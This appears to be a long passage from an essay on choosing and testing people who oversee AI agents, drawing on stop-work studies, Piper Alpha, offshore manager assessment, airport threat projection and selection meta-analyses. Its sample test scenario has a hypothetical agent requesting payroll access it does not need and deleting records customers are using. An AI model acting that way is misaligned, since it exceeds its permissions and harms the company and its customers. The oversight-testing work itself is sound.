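Many dangerous industries give workers stop-work authority, the right to stop a job that they consider unsafe. Workers don't always use it. A safety specialist quoted by SHRM, the American association for human resources professionals, says they may hold back because they are new to the job or the crew, feel intimidated, or hear from colleagues that the job has always been done this way. This is one practitioner's experience, but it is consistent with research. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets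 done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) found that stopping depends on social, technical and procedural circumstances as well as individual willingness.

Havinga, Bancroft and Rae (2021), in *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?*, watched people at work instead of asking them about it afterwards. During a three-month study of a water utility, one of the researchers joined six crews repairing pipes. Lone workers handed over all or part of almost half their jobs, and on more than half the days observed, a crew stopped at least one job.

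The crews stopped jobs because another crew had better equipment or more people, or because the job would outlast their shift. They hardly saw these as safety decisions. After stopping, they called the dispatchers, explained what the job needed and went to the next one. Nobody asked them to justify stopping, and they knew colleagues had stopped because of tiredness without being punished. When a job was urgent and no other crew was available, they carried on.

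Written procedures rarely made anyone stop. The researcher saw only one case, in which a job turned out to be inside a railway corridor and so required a rail observer. Crews ignored other requirements they considered impossible to meet, because the next crew would have had the same problem. Stopping made sense to them only if it led to a better way of doing the work.

The high rate cannot be compared with the pilots' low rate because Havinga and colleagues counted any job that a crew left unfinished, or considered leaving unfinished, as a stop-work decision, including many with no immediate danger. The study also covers only one organisation, but it shows that people can stop work routinely without unusual courage if they have somewhere to send the job.

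Havinga and colleagues cite research in which assertiveness training made people more willing to challenge superiors during exercises. However, the broader crew training programmes that included it have not been shown to improve safety. This is another sign that willingness in an exercise or interview may not carry over to work.

### Selecting for willingness or securing it

People who favour selection can point out that a right to stop is useless unless someone notices the danger, judges it serious enough and presses the button, and people may differ in how readily they do this. The pilot survey gives this view some support. Pilots who had only gone around in the past five years differed from pilots who had only continued, and on eight of nine measures of awareness the gap between them was wider than the gap between the randomly assigned groups. We would expect this if some pilots were consistently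 more alert to risk than others.

But their employers may differ too. Of the pilots who had only gone around, 35 per cent were based in South America, compared with 2 per cent of those who had only continued. Airlines in different regions may differ in how they train pilots or how strictly they enforce the rule, so the difference between the two groups could reflect company practice more than personality.

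One reason to rely on rules and protection is that the same people behave differently in different circumstances. About half of the surveyed pilots had both gone around and continued an unstable approach within five years. A couple of airlines also told Blajev and Curtis that their compliance was close to 100 per cent, but they said so off the record, so nobody outside can check the figures. If the figures are accurate, better hiring could not explain such a large difference from the usual 3 to 5 per cent.

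Selection helps less when people rarely stop than when they already stop in half of the cases where they should. Suppose pilots go around in 5 per cent of unstable approaches, and an airline interviews applicants and hires the third who seem most willing to do so. If the interview correlated 0.42 with readiness to go around on a given occasion, which is optimistic, the pilots hired would go around in about 10 per cent of unstable approaches. Even a perfect interview could raise their rate only to 15 per cent, because they would then account for all the go-arounds among the applicants.

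Rules alone are not enough either, since the pilots had one and mostly ignored it. Blajev and Curtis recommend automatic alerts for unstable approaches, which they think could be the most effective single measure. With an alert, a junior pilot can point to a fact instead of setting a personal opinion against the captain's. They also want airlines to set targets for compliance and to follow up every unstable landing without punishing the crew. For AI oversight, the equivalent would be to review missed halts even when no harm resulted, so that overseers don't get feedback only on their unnecessary halts.

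Blajev and Curtis also warn against rules that make no sense in practice. For example, an airline might require a go-around if the aircraft hasn't touched down within seven seconds of reaching the runway. On a long, dry runway, the crew could agree beforehand to allow ten seconds. An employer could similarly let overseers allow more leeway for actions that are easy to undo, as long as the employer and overseers agree on it before the shift rather than during an alarm.

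Overseers also need protection when they stop a system that turns out to be working properly. The specialist quoted by SHRM wants workers to have immunity from all negative consequences, and managers to review every stop-work report promptly. ICW Group, an American insurer, explains that US workers who refuse a dangerous task are legally protected only if they genuinely believe it could cause death or serious injury and, where possible, have first asked the employer to remove the danger. This protection may not cover an overseer who stops a suspicious payment, because the threat is to someone else's money and there is no time to ask the employer first.

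The European Union's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) refers to Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone", in which the person nearest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure. Overseers who expect to be blamed for every miss may halt too often, while those who expect to be blamed for every false halt may halt too rarely. Full immunity would also cause problems, since an employer still needs to deal with someone who repeatedly stops sound systems. It would be fairer to judge overseers on their record over many cases and the reasons they noted at the time, and not to punish any single halt made in good faith.

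The employer can also make stopping easier. An overseer has much less reason to hesitate over a button that pauses an agent for two minutes and lets it resume where it left off than over one that forces a three-hour restart. A queue where colleagues check held payments would help the overseer in the same way the second crew helped the water workers.

An interview is still useful for rejecting candidates who would wait for permission while the payment goes through, or who can't explain why an irreversible action calls for more caution. Before asking the supplier question, the employer should decide what will happen to an overseer who holds the payment and turns out to be wrong, because good candidates may well ask.

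## Simulated emergencies and planted faults

A simulated emergency lets assessors see how a candidate acts under time pressure, whereas an interviewer who asks about a suspicious payment has to trust the candidate's answer. The offshore oil industry has used simulated emergencies to assess managers since a disaster in 1988. Airports test screeners during normal work by adding images of weapons to X-rays of passengers' bags. Data from one airport suggest that screeners who catch more of these planted threats also catch more of the real weapons that testers try to smuggle through. But assessors needed about a hundred planted threats per person to tell good screeners from weaker ones with even modest reliability. One simulated emergency is not enough to assess a candidate reliably either.

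### Inaction on Piper Alpha

On 6 July 1988, the night shift on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, started a pump that the day shift had disabled for maintenance. The explosions and fires that followed killed 167 men. Many of the crew went to the accommodation block to await evacuation, as their training required. According to the American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *Piper Alpha case history*, 81 people died there of smoke inhalation while waiting for instructions, but none were given.

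The offshore installation manager, the most senior person on board, should have given those instructions. Lord Cullen, who led the public inquiry, found that the manager "took no initiative in an attempt to save life" (quoted in Marcella and Lockerbie, *The information environment and information behaviour of the Offshore Installation Manager*). Cullen thought the manager would quickly have realised that the platform's safety systems were useless, and that getting the men out of the accommodation would have been the lesser of two evils. If so, the manager noticed and understood the danger but failed to decide or act.

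Rhona Flin, a psychologist at the University of Aberdeen, told Newswise in 2010 that managers had been reluctant to shut down Piper Alpha and two connected platforms. They did not fully assess the growing crisis and acted too late. Restarting a platform can take days, so they had a strong reason to hesitate, as would an AI overseer whose stop button forces a long restart.

British law had required each installation to have a manager since 1971, but at first there were no guidelines on competence. Companies mostly appointed former officers from the Royal Navy or the merchant navy, because commanding a ship seemed the most similar job.

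### How oil companies chose their managers

For *Selecting Managers for a Hazardous Environment*, Slaven and Flin (1994) interviewed personnel and operations managers at 38 oil and gas companies in the UK after the disaster. The companies wanted installation managers who had a stable disposition and could lead, communicate, judge soundly and decide quickly. They selected these managers mainly on past performance, appraisal reports and recommendations from other managers. Few companies relied on interview panels, psychometric tests or assessment centres, where candidates do several exercises in front of assessors.

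These records are limited because they mostly describe ordinary work. Flin points out that companies hire managers to run a platform and meet production schedules, and that a manager who does this well may still be unable to handle a crisis. An employer that promotes its most productive analyst to oversee an AI agent takes the same risk.

The interviews were part of a larger project for the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator. HSE's *The selection and training of offshore installation managers for crisis management* (1992) also covered nine companies in Norway and 16 managers who had dealt with a real emergency. The researchers also tested whether managers' personalities were related to how they handled a simulated emergency, but they considered this part of the study too small to support firm conclusions. They used performance in the exercise to judge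 a personality test, which makes sense only if the exercise itself is a good measure.

The project produced 27 recommendations, some on simulated emergencies and formal assessment. By 1994, companies were using simulations more often to train and assess managers. Slaven and Flin thought the results could also help companies choose future managers, provided they collected the data rigorously.

### Running the exercise

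The *Industry Guidelines for the Management of Competence and Training in Emergency Response* (2010), from the industry body Oil & Gas UK, later set out how to assess a manager. The assessors first write a scenario using the platform's own emergency plan, operating procedures and analysis of major hazards. It should test whether the manager can follow the procedure for a familiar emergency and cope with something nobody planned for. Flin suggests companies look for unexpected combinations of failures in their near-miss records.

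The assessors define the required response at each critical decision point in the scenario before the exercise starts. Otherwise they might be tempted to decide afterwards that whatever a confident manager did was right. Some events call for an immediate response, but others require the manager to watch for a while before deciding what to do, if anything, so a manager who reacts to everything won't do well.

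*Practical Emergency Management* describes how a good manager would handle a gas leak that explodes in the middle of the night, leaving three men missing. Its author, Larken, was a rear admiral who supervised the Royal Navy's advanced submarine training and later ran a firm that trained emergency managers. In his example, the manager reaches the command centre within two minutes of the alarm and, about a minute later, tells the team what is happening and what the objectives are. By seven minutes after the explosion, the manager has reviewed the situation again, and later spends three minutes developing two main options.

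Meanwhile, the manager has to notice smaller cues without getting absorbed in them. One man is setting up a display he has never used, a supervisor seems unwell, and pressure readings suggest a valve may not have closed. Larken says managers under pressure repeatedly get drawn into the details of fighting the fire or counting people when they should be thinking about where the emergency is heading.

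OGUK recommends a team of assessors that includes a qualified assessor and an expert who knows the platform and its hazards. If possible, someone who has done the job should take part. A line manager who needs the candidate to work the next trip offshore should not be an assessor, because of the conflict of interest. Candidates learn the criteria and get to know the facilities before the assessment, and discuss their decisions with the assessors afterwards.

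OGUK also warns that the result will "seldom" be a simple pass or fail. The company is supposed to consider the exercise together with the manager's training, appraisals and handling of past incidents. That is sensible for someone the company has known for years, but an employer with 200 applicants for a new job needs a cutoff score.

### A scenario for an AI overseer

In the ten-minute exercise below, the candidate watches an agent delete old test data from a company's database. Before it starts, the candidate has a few minutes to read the agent's instructions and the list of files it may delete.

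| Time | What happens | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| 1:40 | An alert warns of an unusually large number of deletions. Every file is on the approved list. | Let the agent run |
| 4:15 | There is no alert. The agent requests access to the payroll system, which it doesn't need. | Refuse the request within 60 seconds, but let the rest of the work continue |
| 6:30 | A manager rings to say the agent has frozen. The status screen shows that it is waiting for a scheduled backup. | Let the agent run |
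| 8:20 | There is no alert. The agent starts deleting records that customers are using. | Halt the agent within 30 seconds |

Neither fault triggers a warning, and both warnings that do appear are false, so a candidate can't pass just by following them. Other scenarios should include correct warnings, or candidates will learn to ignore all warnings. If a candidate halts the agent at 1:40, the assessors record a false halt and restart the agent so that the later events still take place.

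Suppose the employer runs ten such scenarios, with 20 faults and 20 sound events in total. Candidates pass if they respond correctly to at least 16 faults in time and wrongly intervene in no more than four sound events. If each decision is independent, their chances are:

| Candidate | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Intervenes every time | 0% |
| Never intervenes | 0% |
| Intervenes at random half the time | Less than 0.01% |
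| Catches 70% of faults and interrupts 30% of sound events | 6% |
| Catches 90% of faults and interrupts 10% of sound events | 92% |

Employers may want to add a rule that anyone who lets the agent delete customers' records fails automatically. If each of the ten scenarios includes one attempted deletion, this rule would reject about 65 per cent of the people who catch 90 per cent of faults, because they would have to catch all ten to pass.

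The employer can calculate sensitivity and threshold from the hits and false halts, but the threshold will be a weak guide to behaviour at work because half of the events in the test are faulty.

### Behavioural rating scales and rater agreement

A log of halts shows whether candidates acted in time, but not why some were late. Assessors can record the reasons with a behavioural rating scale, which describes what a person at each level of performance does. It works like the scoring guide for a structured interview, except that assessors score what candidates do rather than what they say they would do.

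Crichton, Lauche and Flin (2006), in *Incident Command Skills in the Management of an Oil Industry Drilling Incident*, suggest what the headings might be. They interviewed seven members of the onshore team that had dealt with a serious equipment failure in the Gulf of Mexico. They identified five command skills: decision making, situation awareness (knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next), communication, leadership and teamwork. An overseer who works alone needs the first two most. For situation awareness, a scale could look like this:

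| Score | What the assessor sees |
|---|---|
| 1 | Deals with each alert separately and can't say what the agent is working on |
| 3 | Can say what the agent is doing now, but doesn't look at its next steps |
| 5 | Identifies the step that could do most damage and checks it before the agent gets there |

The top score is for looking ahead, which Larken found was one of the last skills emergency managers learn. The low scores on other scales could describe behaviour he saw in people under stress. Some denied there was a problem and busied themselves with trivia. Others guessed, reused their last answer, or froze. Some understood the situation and decided well, but then organised people badly.

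The employer can train raters by having them score recordings of past exercises, compare their scores with agreed ones and discuss the differences. The raters should then score new recordings separately, so that the employer can check how well they agree with each other.

The percentage of cases in which they agree can mislead. Suppose two raters each pass 80 of 100 candidates and agree on 80 of them. They would agree on 68 by chance alone, even if they handed out passes at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

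kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The two raters' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68), or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so they need more training.

Offshore assessment has depended heavily on raters' judgements, and in 2000 Lyons saw no suitable alternative yet. An employer testing AI overseers needs raters only to judge a candidate's reasoning, because software can log when the candidate intervened and how many records the agent had deleted by then.

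### Why one scenario is not enough

Even perfect agreement between raters would not make one scenario a good test. A candidate may do well because they once worked with that kind of database, or badly because they misread one line. Both raters will agree about the performance, but it may not be typical of the candidate.

Suppose 30 per cent of the variance in scores comes from lasting differences between candidates, 50 per cent from how well a particular scenario suits each of them, and 20 per cent from rater error. Scores from two raters who watch the same exercise will correlate 0.80, which is respectable. But candidates' scores in two scenarios will correlate only 0.30. Adding a second rater would raise the reliability from 0.30 to 0.33, while adding a second scenario would raise it to 0.46.

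The Spearman–Brown formula, which gives the reliability of a longer questionnaire, also works for scenarios. The table applies it to scenarios with a reliability of 0.30 each. The last column shows what happens if the employer passes the top-scoring half of candidates.

| Scenarios | Reliability | Share of the truly better half who fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 32% |
| 5 | 0.68 | 19% |
| 10 | 0.81 | 14% |

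If the correlation between scenarios is 0.30, five scenarios are a reasonable minimum, and an assessment needs about ten to reach a reliability of 0.80. The 0.30 is an assumption, and the employer should replace it with the actual correlation after testing a few dozen people.

Ten simulated offshore emergencies would take days to run, since each needs a team of role-players and may last for hours. The exercises that Lyons observed covered 14 scenarios, from a helicopter crash to a tanker driver who banged his head, and required organisers, assessors and an emergency team for the candidate to lead. An AI overseer's scenarios can be much shorter, and ten of them would take less than two hours. But short scenarios leave out the long quiet stretches of the job, so the employer could instead spread some of the events over one long session.

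Using more scenarios makes the score more reliable but doesn't show that it predicts performance in real emergencies. That prediction is hard to test for offshore managers because most face a major emergency only once or twice in a career, if ever. Larken insists that experts can assess how people perform under pressure, but this is a practitioner's judgement, and his firm sold such assessments. Airports provide better evidence because screeners face many test cases.

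### Fictional bombs in real baggage

Applicants for screening jobs can take the X-ray Object Recognition Test. Threat image projection tests screeners while they work by inserting a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag, usually in 1 to 4 per cent of bags. Screeners press a button when they suspect a threat and learn immediately whether the system had inserted one. Hofer and Schwaninger explain in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a message also appears if the screener fails to spot the image within a set time, so a late response counts as a miss.

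The idea is older than airport security, as Schwaninger and Wales show in *One year later* by quoting a 1964 remark that people had often suggested something similar for radar monitors and industrial inspectors. According to Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, many countries now require airports to use projection. The fictional threats are meant partly to keep screeners alert, since people are more likely to miss things they rarely see. Airports also use the results to identify weak screeners, and some reward or penalise staff based on them.

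In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues examined whether this is fair by analysing about 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The Spearman–Brown formula accurately described how reliability rose with the number of threats. The table shows how many threats the airport needed per screener.

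| Reliability | First half-year | Last half-year | Average over four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 93 | 189 | 125 |
| 0.8 | 159 | 324 | 214 |
| 0.9 | 357 | 728 | 481 |

The figures for the first half-year imply a reliability of about 0.02 for a single threat. This is far below the 0.30 assumed for a scenario, which is expected because each threat takes seconds and yields only a hit or a miss. Buser and colleagues recommend a reliability of at least 0.8 when the result has consequences for the screener, such as compulsory retraining. In the last half-year, 82 per cent of screeners had seen too few threats for their results to reach 0.8.

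The airport needed more threat images over time because screeners were catching more of them. When nearly everyone scores above 90 per cent, it is hard to tell which screeners are better than the rest. Replacing the easiest images with harder ones solves this. Similarly, if all of an employer's overseers catch every planted fault, the employer should make the faults harder to catch before concluding that everyone is excellent.

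Buser and colleagues then compared screeners' scores on fictional threats with their results in 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to get real prohibited items through security. Screeners found 79 per cent of the items on average. The odds of passing a covert test rose by almost half with each standard deviation increase in a screener's score on fictional threats, which would raise a 79 per cent chance of finding the item to about 85 per cent.

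The study of airport screeners is some of the best evidence available that planted faults measure a real ability to detect threats, because the screeners had no warning of the covert tests and the weapons were physical objects. But it does not show that scores on fictional threats predict later scores in covert tests, because the researchers averaged each screener's results on fictional threats from the six months before and after a covert test. They also studied only one airport, and an earlier study that they cite found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another. Screeners did better on fictional threats than in covert tests, so an overseer who catches 90 per cent of planted faults may well catch a smaller share of real ones.

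The system also gave the researchers no usable record of false alarms, so a screener who pressed the button for every bag would have had a perfect score. Some projection systems solve this by inserting images of complete, harmless bags as well. An employer who plants faults in an AI system also needs to check a sample of ordinary halts to see how many were unnecessary.

### Testing overseers after appointment

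A person who passes the exercise when hired may get worse in a job where little happens, so other industries test people again. In the United States, the federal regulation 10 CFR 55.59 requires nuclear control-room operators to pass an operating test every year and a written examination in each requalification programme, which can last no more than two years. OGUK expects offshore managers to keep practising, and recommends further training if they don't get the chance to practise on their platform.

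Unlike scheduled tests, planted faults show how people respond when they haven't prepared and don't know that anybody is watching. But some emergencies are too dangerous or disruptive to plant in a working system. OGUK notes that companies can't realistically simulate every emergency on a platform full of oil and gas, and sends people ashore to practise the rest. A person overseeing an AI system might similarly face small planted faults every week and a simulated failure of the whole system once a year.

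Planted faults are already familiar in AI research. The coding-agent experiment used them, and Spain's AI supervisory agency recommends a "forced error" mode for test environments. Using them in live work requires more care. If the agent proposes a false payment as a test and the overseer misses it, the software must block the payment. The employer must also keep planted cases out of its real records.

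How long the test takes depends on the volume of work. At the airport, the system inserted threats into 2.9 per cent of bags. At that rate, an overseer who reviews 400 actions a shift would see 100 planted faults in about nine shifts, but one who reviews 20 would need about 170. In the lower-volume job, planted faults would mainly keep the overseer alert, and the employer would have to rely on simulated scenarios to compare people.

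Planting faults to test an overseer also changes the overseer's job. If 1 per cent of the agent's actions are really faulty and the employer plants faults in another 2.9 per cent, about three-quarters of the faults the overseer sees will be planted. The overseer may then halt the agent more readily, which is useful if missing a fault could cause serious harm. The employer therefore shouldn't assume that performance will stay the same if the planting stops.

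Feedback also carries a risk. Buser and colleagues warn that screeners who only ever see fictional threats may assume a bag is safe once the system tells them it did not insert a fictional threat. Similarly, an AI overseer who has come to expect tests could easily take the message "this was not a test" as permission to restart the agent, when it should mean that the fault may be real and needs investigating.

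### Can people learn to pass?

Candidates tell each other about scenarios, and a scenario that everyone knows tests only whether they have heard about it. Familiarity may also partly explain the airport's rising scores. The airport replaced at least 10 per cent of its images each year, but Buser and colleagues could not tell whether screeners had become better at finding threats or had learned to recognise the images. Hofer and Schwaninger recommend a large library that represents the threats screeners should be looking for.

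An employer can also reuse a scenario but change the correct answer. In the database exercise, the files behind the first alert could be missing from the approved list the next time. Candidates would then need to check the list, because anyone who relied on remembering that the alert was false would get it wrong. If the collection of faults is broad enough, learning to catch them all is much like learning the job.

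A harder problem is that candidates know the exercise isn't real. They expect something to go wrong, and they know that nobody will lose money and that the session will end in two hours. The Royal Navy tries to make up for this with extreme pressure. Larken reports that about 25 per cent of candidates fail its submarine command course, although they are already trained and experienced in emergency command. But he advises against such pressure in industrial training, and thinks gentle stimulation is enough for people to learn to manage a fast-moving situation.

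Realism matters less for ranking people than for predicting how many faults they will catch. If awareness of the test improves everyone's score by about the same amount, the best candidates will still rank highest. The airport results fit this view. Screeners did better on fictional threats than in covert tests, but those who scored higher on one tended to score higher on the other. Realism matters more for judging willingness to stop, because a false halt has no consequences in an exercise.

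The third objection is that passing an exercise shows how well somebody has been taught rather than how suitable they are. Larken's own observations partly support this, because emergency managers who at first concentrated on past and present events learned to think further ahead with training. A test that only trained people can pass would reject applicants who might have become excellent overseers after a month of training. The submarine course suggests that training doesn't remove all differences between people, but it is an unusually harsh test of an unusual group.

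How much this matters depends on when the employer uses the exercise. In OGUK's sequence, the company selects the manager, provides training and practice scenarios, and then carries out the formal assessment. By that point, it doesn't matter whether the manager's skill comes from talent or teaching. An employer who wants to use the exercise on untrained applicants should first give them all the same short course on the system, its controls and its common faults. This will keep applicants from failing because they couldn't find the stop button, though people who have done similar work will still have an advantage.

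## Comparing and combining the tools

An employer with 200 applicants can't put them all through a short course and ten simulated emergencies, so it has to narrow the field with cheaper tools first. It must decide which tools to use, in what order, and how much weight to give each. In ordinary jobs, structured interviews and job knowledge tests predict performance slightly better than the other tools, and two different tools together usually predict it better than one. But this research doesn't show how well any tool predicts decisions in an emergency, and most employers will have too few overseers to find out for themselves.

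### Validity in ordinary jobs

*Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reworked earlier meta-analyses to compare about two dozen selection tools. The table shows the five with the highest validity among those most relevant here, next to the estimates from Schmidt and Hunter's well-known 1998 summary. The upper ends of the ranges are calculated from the published standard deviations.

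| Tool | Validity (2022) | Standard deviation between settings | Middle 80% of settings | Validity (1998) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.42 | 0.19 | 0.18 to 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.23 to 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Biodata | 0.38 | 0.09 | 0.26 to 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Work sample | 0.33 | 0.09 | 0.21 to 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.13 to 0.49 | 0.51 |

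The 2022 figures include a correction for unreliable measures of performance. For job knowledge tests, the average correlation in the original studies was 0.31. Dividing that by the square root of 0.60, a typical reliability for supervisors' ratings, gives 0.40.

In a work sample, the candidate does part of the job under observation, for example by handling a simulated emergency. Biodata questionnaires ask about a person's past life and work. The kind in the table gives points for answers that correlated with good performance in a large group of employees. Its validity varies less than that of interviews, which would suit a cautious employer, but a company with eight overseers has too few to build one.

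Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings*, note that the leading tools are specific to the job, while general tests of ability and personality tend to do less well. Personality questionnaires predict better when they ask how people behave at work, with validities of 0.23 for emotional stability and 0.25 for conscientiousness, compared with 0.09 and 0.19 for general questionnaires. Years of job experience have a validity of only 0.07.

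All these figures are for overall job performance, mostly measured by supervisors' ratings of ordinary work. An interview may not predict correct halts with a validity of 0.42, and the tools might rank in a different order for decisions made in thirty seconds.

The order might well change. Psychologists distinguish typical performance, which is what people do over months, from maximum performance, which is what they can do for a short time when they try hard. Sackett and colleagues illustrate maximum performance with a soldier repairing a radio while an observer ticks off each step. They expect ability to matter more for maximum performance because effort varies less. An overseer's job needs typical performance while watching a quiet screen for six hours, and something closer to maximum performance in the half-minute after an alarm. The figure for cognitive ability may therefore be too low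 for responding to alarms, although nobody seems to have tested this with overseers.

### Correcting for range restriction

The fall in the estimate for cognitive ability from 0.51 to 0.31 comes largely from a dispute about range restriction. If researchers know how much narrower the spread of scores is among people hired than among applicants, they can estimate what the correlation would be among all applicants:

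corrected correlation = *Ur* ÷ √[1 + (*U*² − 1)*r*²]

Here *r* is the correlation among the people hired, and *U* is the standard deviation of applicants' scores divided by that of the people hired. Suppose *r* is 0.25 and the employer hired the top half of applicants on this test. The standard deviation among those hired is then 0.60 of the standard deviation among applicants, so *U* is 1.67 and the corrected correlation is 0.40.

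Now suppose the employer hired the top half on an interview that correlates 0.50 with the test. The spread of test scores shrinks only to 0.92 of its original value, so *U* is 1.09 and the corrected correlation is 0.27. Strictly, this indirect restriction needs a different formula, but the example shows how much the correction depends on *U*. The formula also assumes that scores relate to performance in the same way among rejected applicants as among those hired, which is hard to check because the rejected applicants never did the job.

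Most studies don't report *U*. In about 80 per cent of the studies in these meta-analyses, researchers tested current employees, who had usually got their jobs by some other method. Only studies that test applicants can supply *U* directly. Earlier meta-analysts often took an average *U* from those few studies and applied it to all the others. In a European meta-analysis of ability tests, a *U* of 1.61 helped to raise the validity from 0.29 to 0.62, although 78 per cent of the studies were of current employees. Sackett and colleagues correct the same data only for unreliable performance measures and use a validity of 0.40.

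They also doubt the *U* of 1.5 behind the 1998 estimate for cognitive ability. Employers would have had to be extremely selective and hire on something almost identical to the test to produce it. In 264 later studies of the same test battery, *U* was only 1.06. Where they had no sound basis for a correction, they made none and accepted that the result might be slightly low. As a check, they applied the largest correction for indirect restriction they considered plausible, which raised the estimates only to 0.34 for ability and 0.45 for structured interviews.

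### The critics' reply

Oh, Le and Roth responded by identifying conditions in which range restriction matters even among current employees. Sackett and colleagues agree that it can matter if the hiring method correlates above about 0.70 with the test and the employer hires a tenth of applicants or fewer. They think such cases are too rare to affect the averages much. They add in their formal reply to these critics, *Correcting for Range Restriction in Meta-Analysis*, that they support corrections whenever researchers have the necessary information.

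Kulikowski objects in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability* that the lower estimate depends on too many subjective decisions. Other critics argue that missing information about range restriction doesn't mean there was none. People tend to move into jobs that suit their abilities and out of jobs that don't, which narrows the spread of scores however the employer hired. Critics also note that studies of applicants and studies of current employees have found similar uncorrected correlations, which would be surprising if only the applicant studies had much range restriction.

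Both sides accept the formula but disagree about *U*, which most of the original researchers never recorded. Making no correction assumes that *U* is 1, which is probably a little low. But a *U* from studies in which employers used the test to hire is probably much too high for the other studies. *Revisiting Case IV* examines a more elaborate correction, for cases in which nobody recorded how the employer chose, and finds that it depends on an untestable assumption about how the unknown hiring method relates to performance. For the older data, a validity somewhat above 0.31 seems more likely than 0.51.

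Newer data give a lower figure. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (Sackett, Demeke and colleagues, 2023) pooled 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and found an average correlation of 0.16 observed and 0.22 corrected. One suggested reason is that manufacturing jobs have declined and teamwork has grown, so employers now count cooperation as part of good performance. If that is right, the fall may mean little for an overseer who works alone and has to reason about what an agent is doing. Critics reply that modern jobs demand more thinking, and that the new estimate also corrects too little.

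Woods and Patterson want employers to give ability tests less weight in graduate and professional hiring now, and perhaps to drop them later, according to a summary of their article (University of Surrey, 2024). *In defence of cognitive ability testing* (Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues, 2025) argues for keeping the tests.

### What a second tool adds

An employer can predict better by combining tools that measure different things. If two tools have validities *r*₁ and *r*₂ and correlate *r*₁₂ with each other, the best weighted total of the two has a validity of:

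*R* = √[(*r*₁² + *r*₂² − 2*r*₁*r*₂*r*₁₂) ÷ (1 − *r*₁₂²)]

If a structured interview has a validity of 0.42, an ability test has a validity of 0.31, and the two correlate at 0.20, their combined validity (*R*) is about 0.48. Weighting them equally gives 0.47, so the exact weights matter little. If the two correlated at 0.70, adding the ability test to the interview would leave the validity at 0.42.

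The same formula shows how much the dispute over cognitive ability matters. If the interview's validity stays at 0.42, the combined validity is 0.44 with the newest estimate for ability and 0.60 with the 1998 one.

The employer's gain also depends on the number of applicants per post. If scores follow a bell curve, the expected gain in performance, in standard deviations, is the combined validity multiplied by the average score of the people hired. The last column shows the gain if the tools predict correct halts much less well than they predict ordinary performance.

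| Share of applicants hired | Their average score | Gain if validity is 0.48 | Gain if validity is 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top half | 0.80 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| Top fifth | 1.40 | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Top tenth | 1.75 | 0.84 | 0.35 |

Even a perfect test doesn't help an employer who has to hire every applicant. The gain from testing is also slightly smaller when few people apply. Hiring the best of five applicants gives an expected gain of 0.56 rather than 0.67, and the gain shrinks further if the best candidates turn the job down. Advertising a post more widely can therefore help as much as adding another test.

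### Weighted totals and minimum scores

A weighted total lets a strong interview make up for a weak knowledge test, whereas minimum scores require a candidate to pass each tool separately. To fill the same number of posts using equally strict minimums on the interview and the ability test, an employer has to set each minimum to admit about the top 41 per cent. The expected gain is then about 0.61 standard deviations, compared with 0.67 for the weighted total. Minimum scores do slightly worse because they reject people who are excellent on one tool and just below the minimum on the other.

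There is still a good argument for setting some minimum scores for overseers. Sterz and colleagues regard knowledge of the relevant facts as necessary for effective oversight, so a candidate who can't tell a refund from a charge shouldn't get the job, however well they come across. The employer can screen out such candidates without rejecting many good ones by setting a low minimum on the knowledge test and then using a weighted total for those who pass. But the employer shouldn't treat the minimum as exact. If the test has a reliability of 0.80, someone whose true level is a quarter of a standard deviation above the minimum will still fail about 29% of the time.

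Any selection method also rejects people who would have done well. Suppose 100 people apply for 20 posts, and the employer uses a total score with a validity of 0.48. On average, about 15 of the 20 people hired will come from the better half of the applicants, and the other 35 people in that half will be rejected. Even a perfect test would reject 30 of them because there are only 20 posts, so better selection could save about five. When good applicants are scarce, an employer can offer those just below the cutoff a second test or some training.

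### Too few overseers to check

An employer who wants to check a tool on its own overseers needs about 194 of them to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.20 at the usual 5 per cent significance level. It needs about 85 to detect a correlation of 0.30, and about 780 to detect one of 0.10. Range restriction increases the number needed. If hiring has shrunk a correlation from 0.30 to 0.19, the employer needs more than 200 people to detect it.

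Most oversight teams are much smaller than this. With 12 overseers, an observed correlation of 0.20 has a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.42 to 0.69, so the tool could be excellent, useless or harmful. A "failed" study of this size gives a manager almost no reason to drop the tool.

A small employer can combine its own result with those from elsewhere. Suppose a structured interview has a validity of 0.10 in a study of 30 overseers whose performance is measured very reliably. The uncertainty in that result is about as large as the variation between settings in the 2022 comparison, so the employer can weight its own result and the comparison's estimate roughly equally, which gives a best estimate of about 0.25. This assumes that overseers' jobs are like the others in the comparison, which is doubtful if performance is measured by correct halts. It would be better for several employers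 to use the same test and the same kinds of planted fault, and pool their results.

Sackett and colleagues also suggest a way to measure range restriction in such a study. While testing its current staff, the employer gives the same test to new applicants without using their scores to hire. Comparing the spread of scores in the two groups gives *U* directly.

### Group differences in scores

Some tools reject more people from one group than from another. The 2022 comparison gives the average score difference between Black and White Americans for each tool, because researchers have more data on this difference than on any other. The table's pass rates for Black applicants are calculated from those differences, assuming that scores in both groups follow bell curves of equal width.

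| Tool | White average minus Black average, in standard deviations | Black applicants who pass if 20% of White applicants do | Black applicants who pass if 80% of White applicants do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability test | 0.79 | 5% | 52% |
| Job knowledge test | 0.54 | 8% | 62% |
| Structured interview | 0.23 | 14% | 73% |

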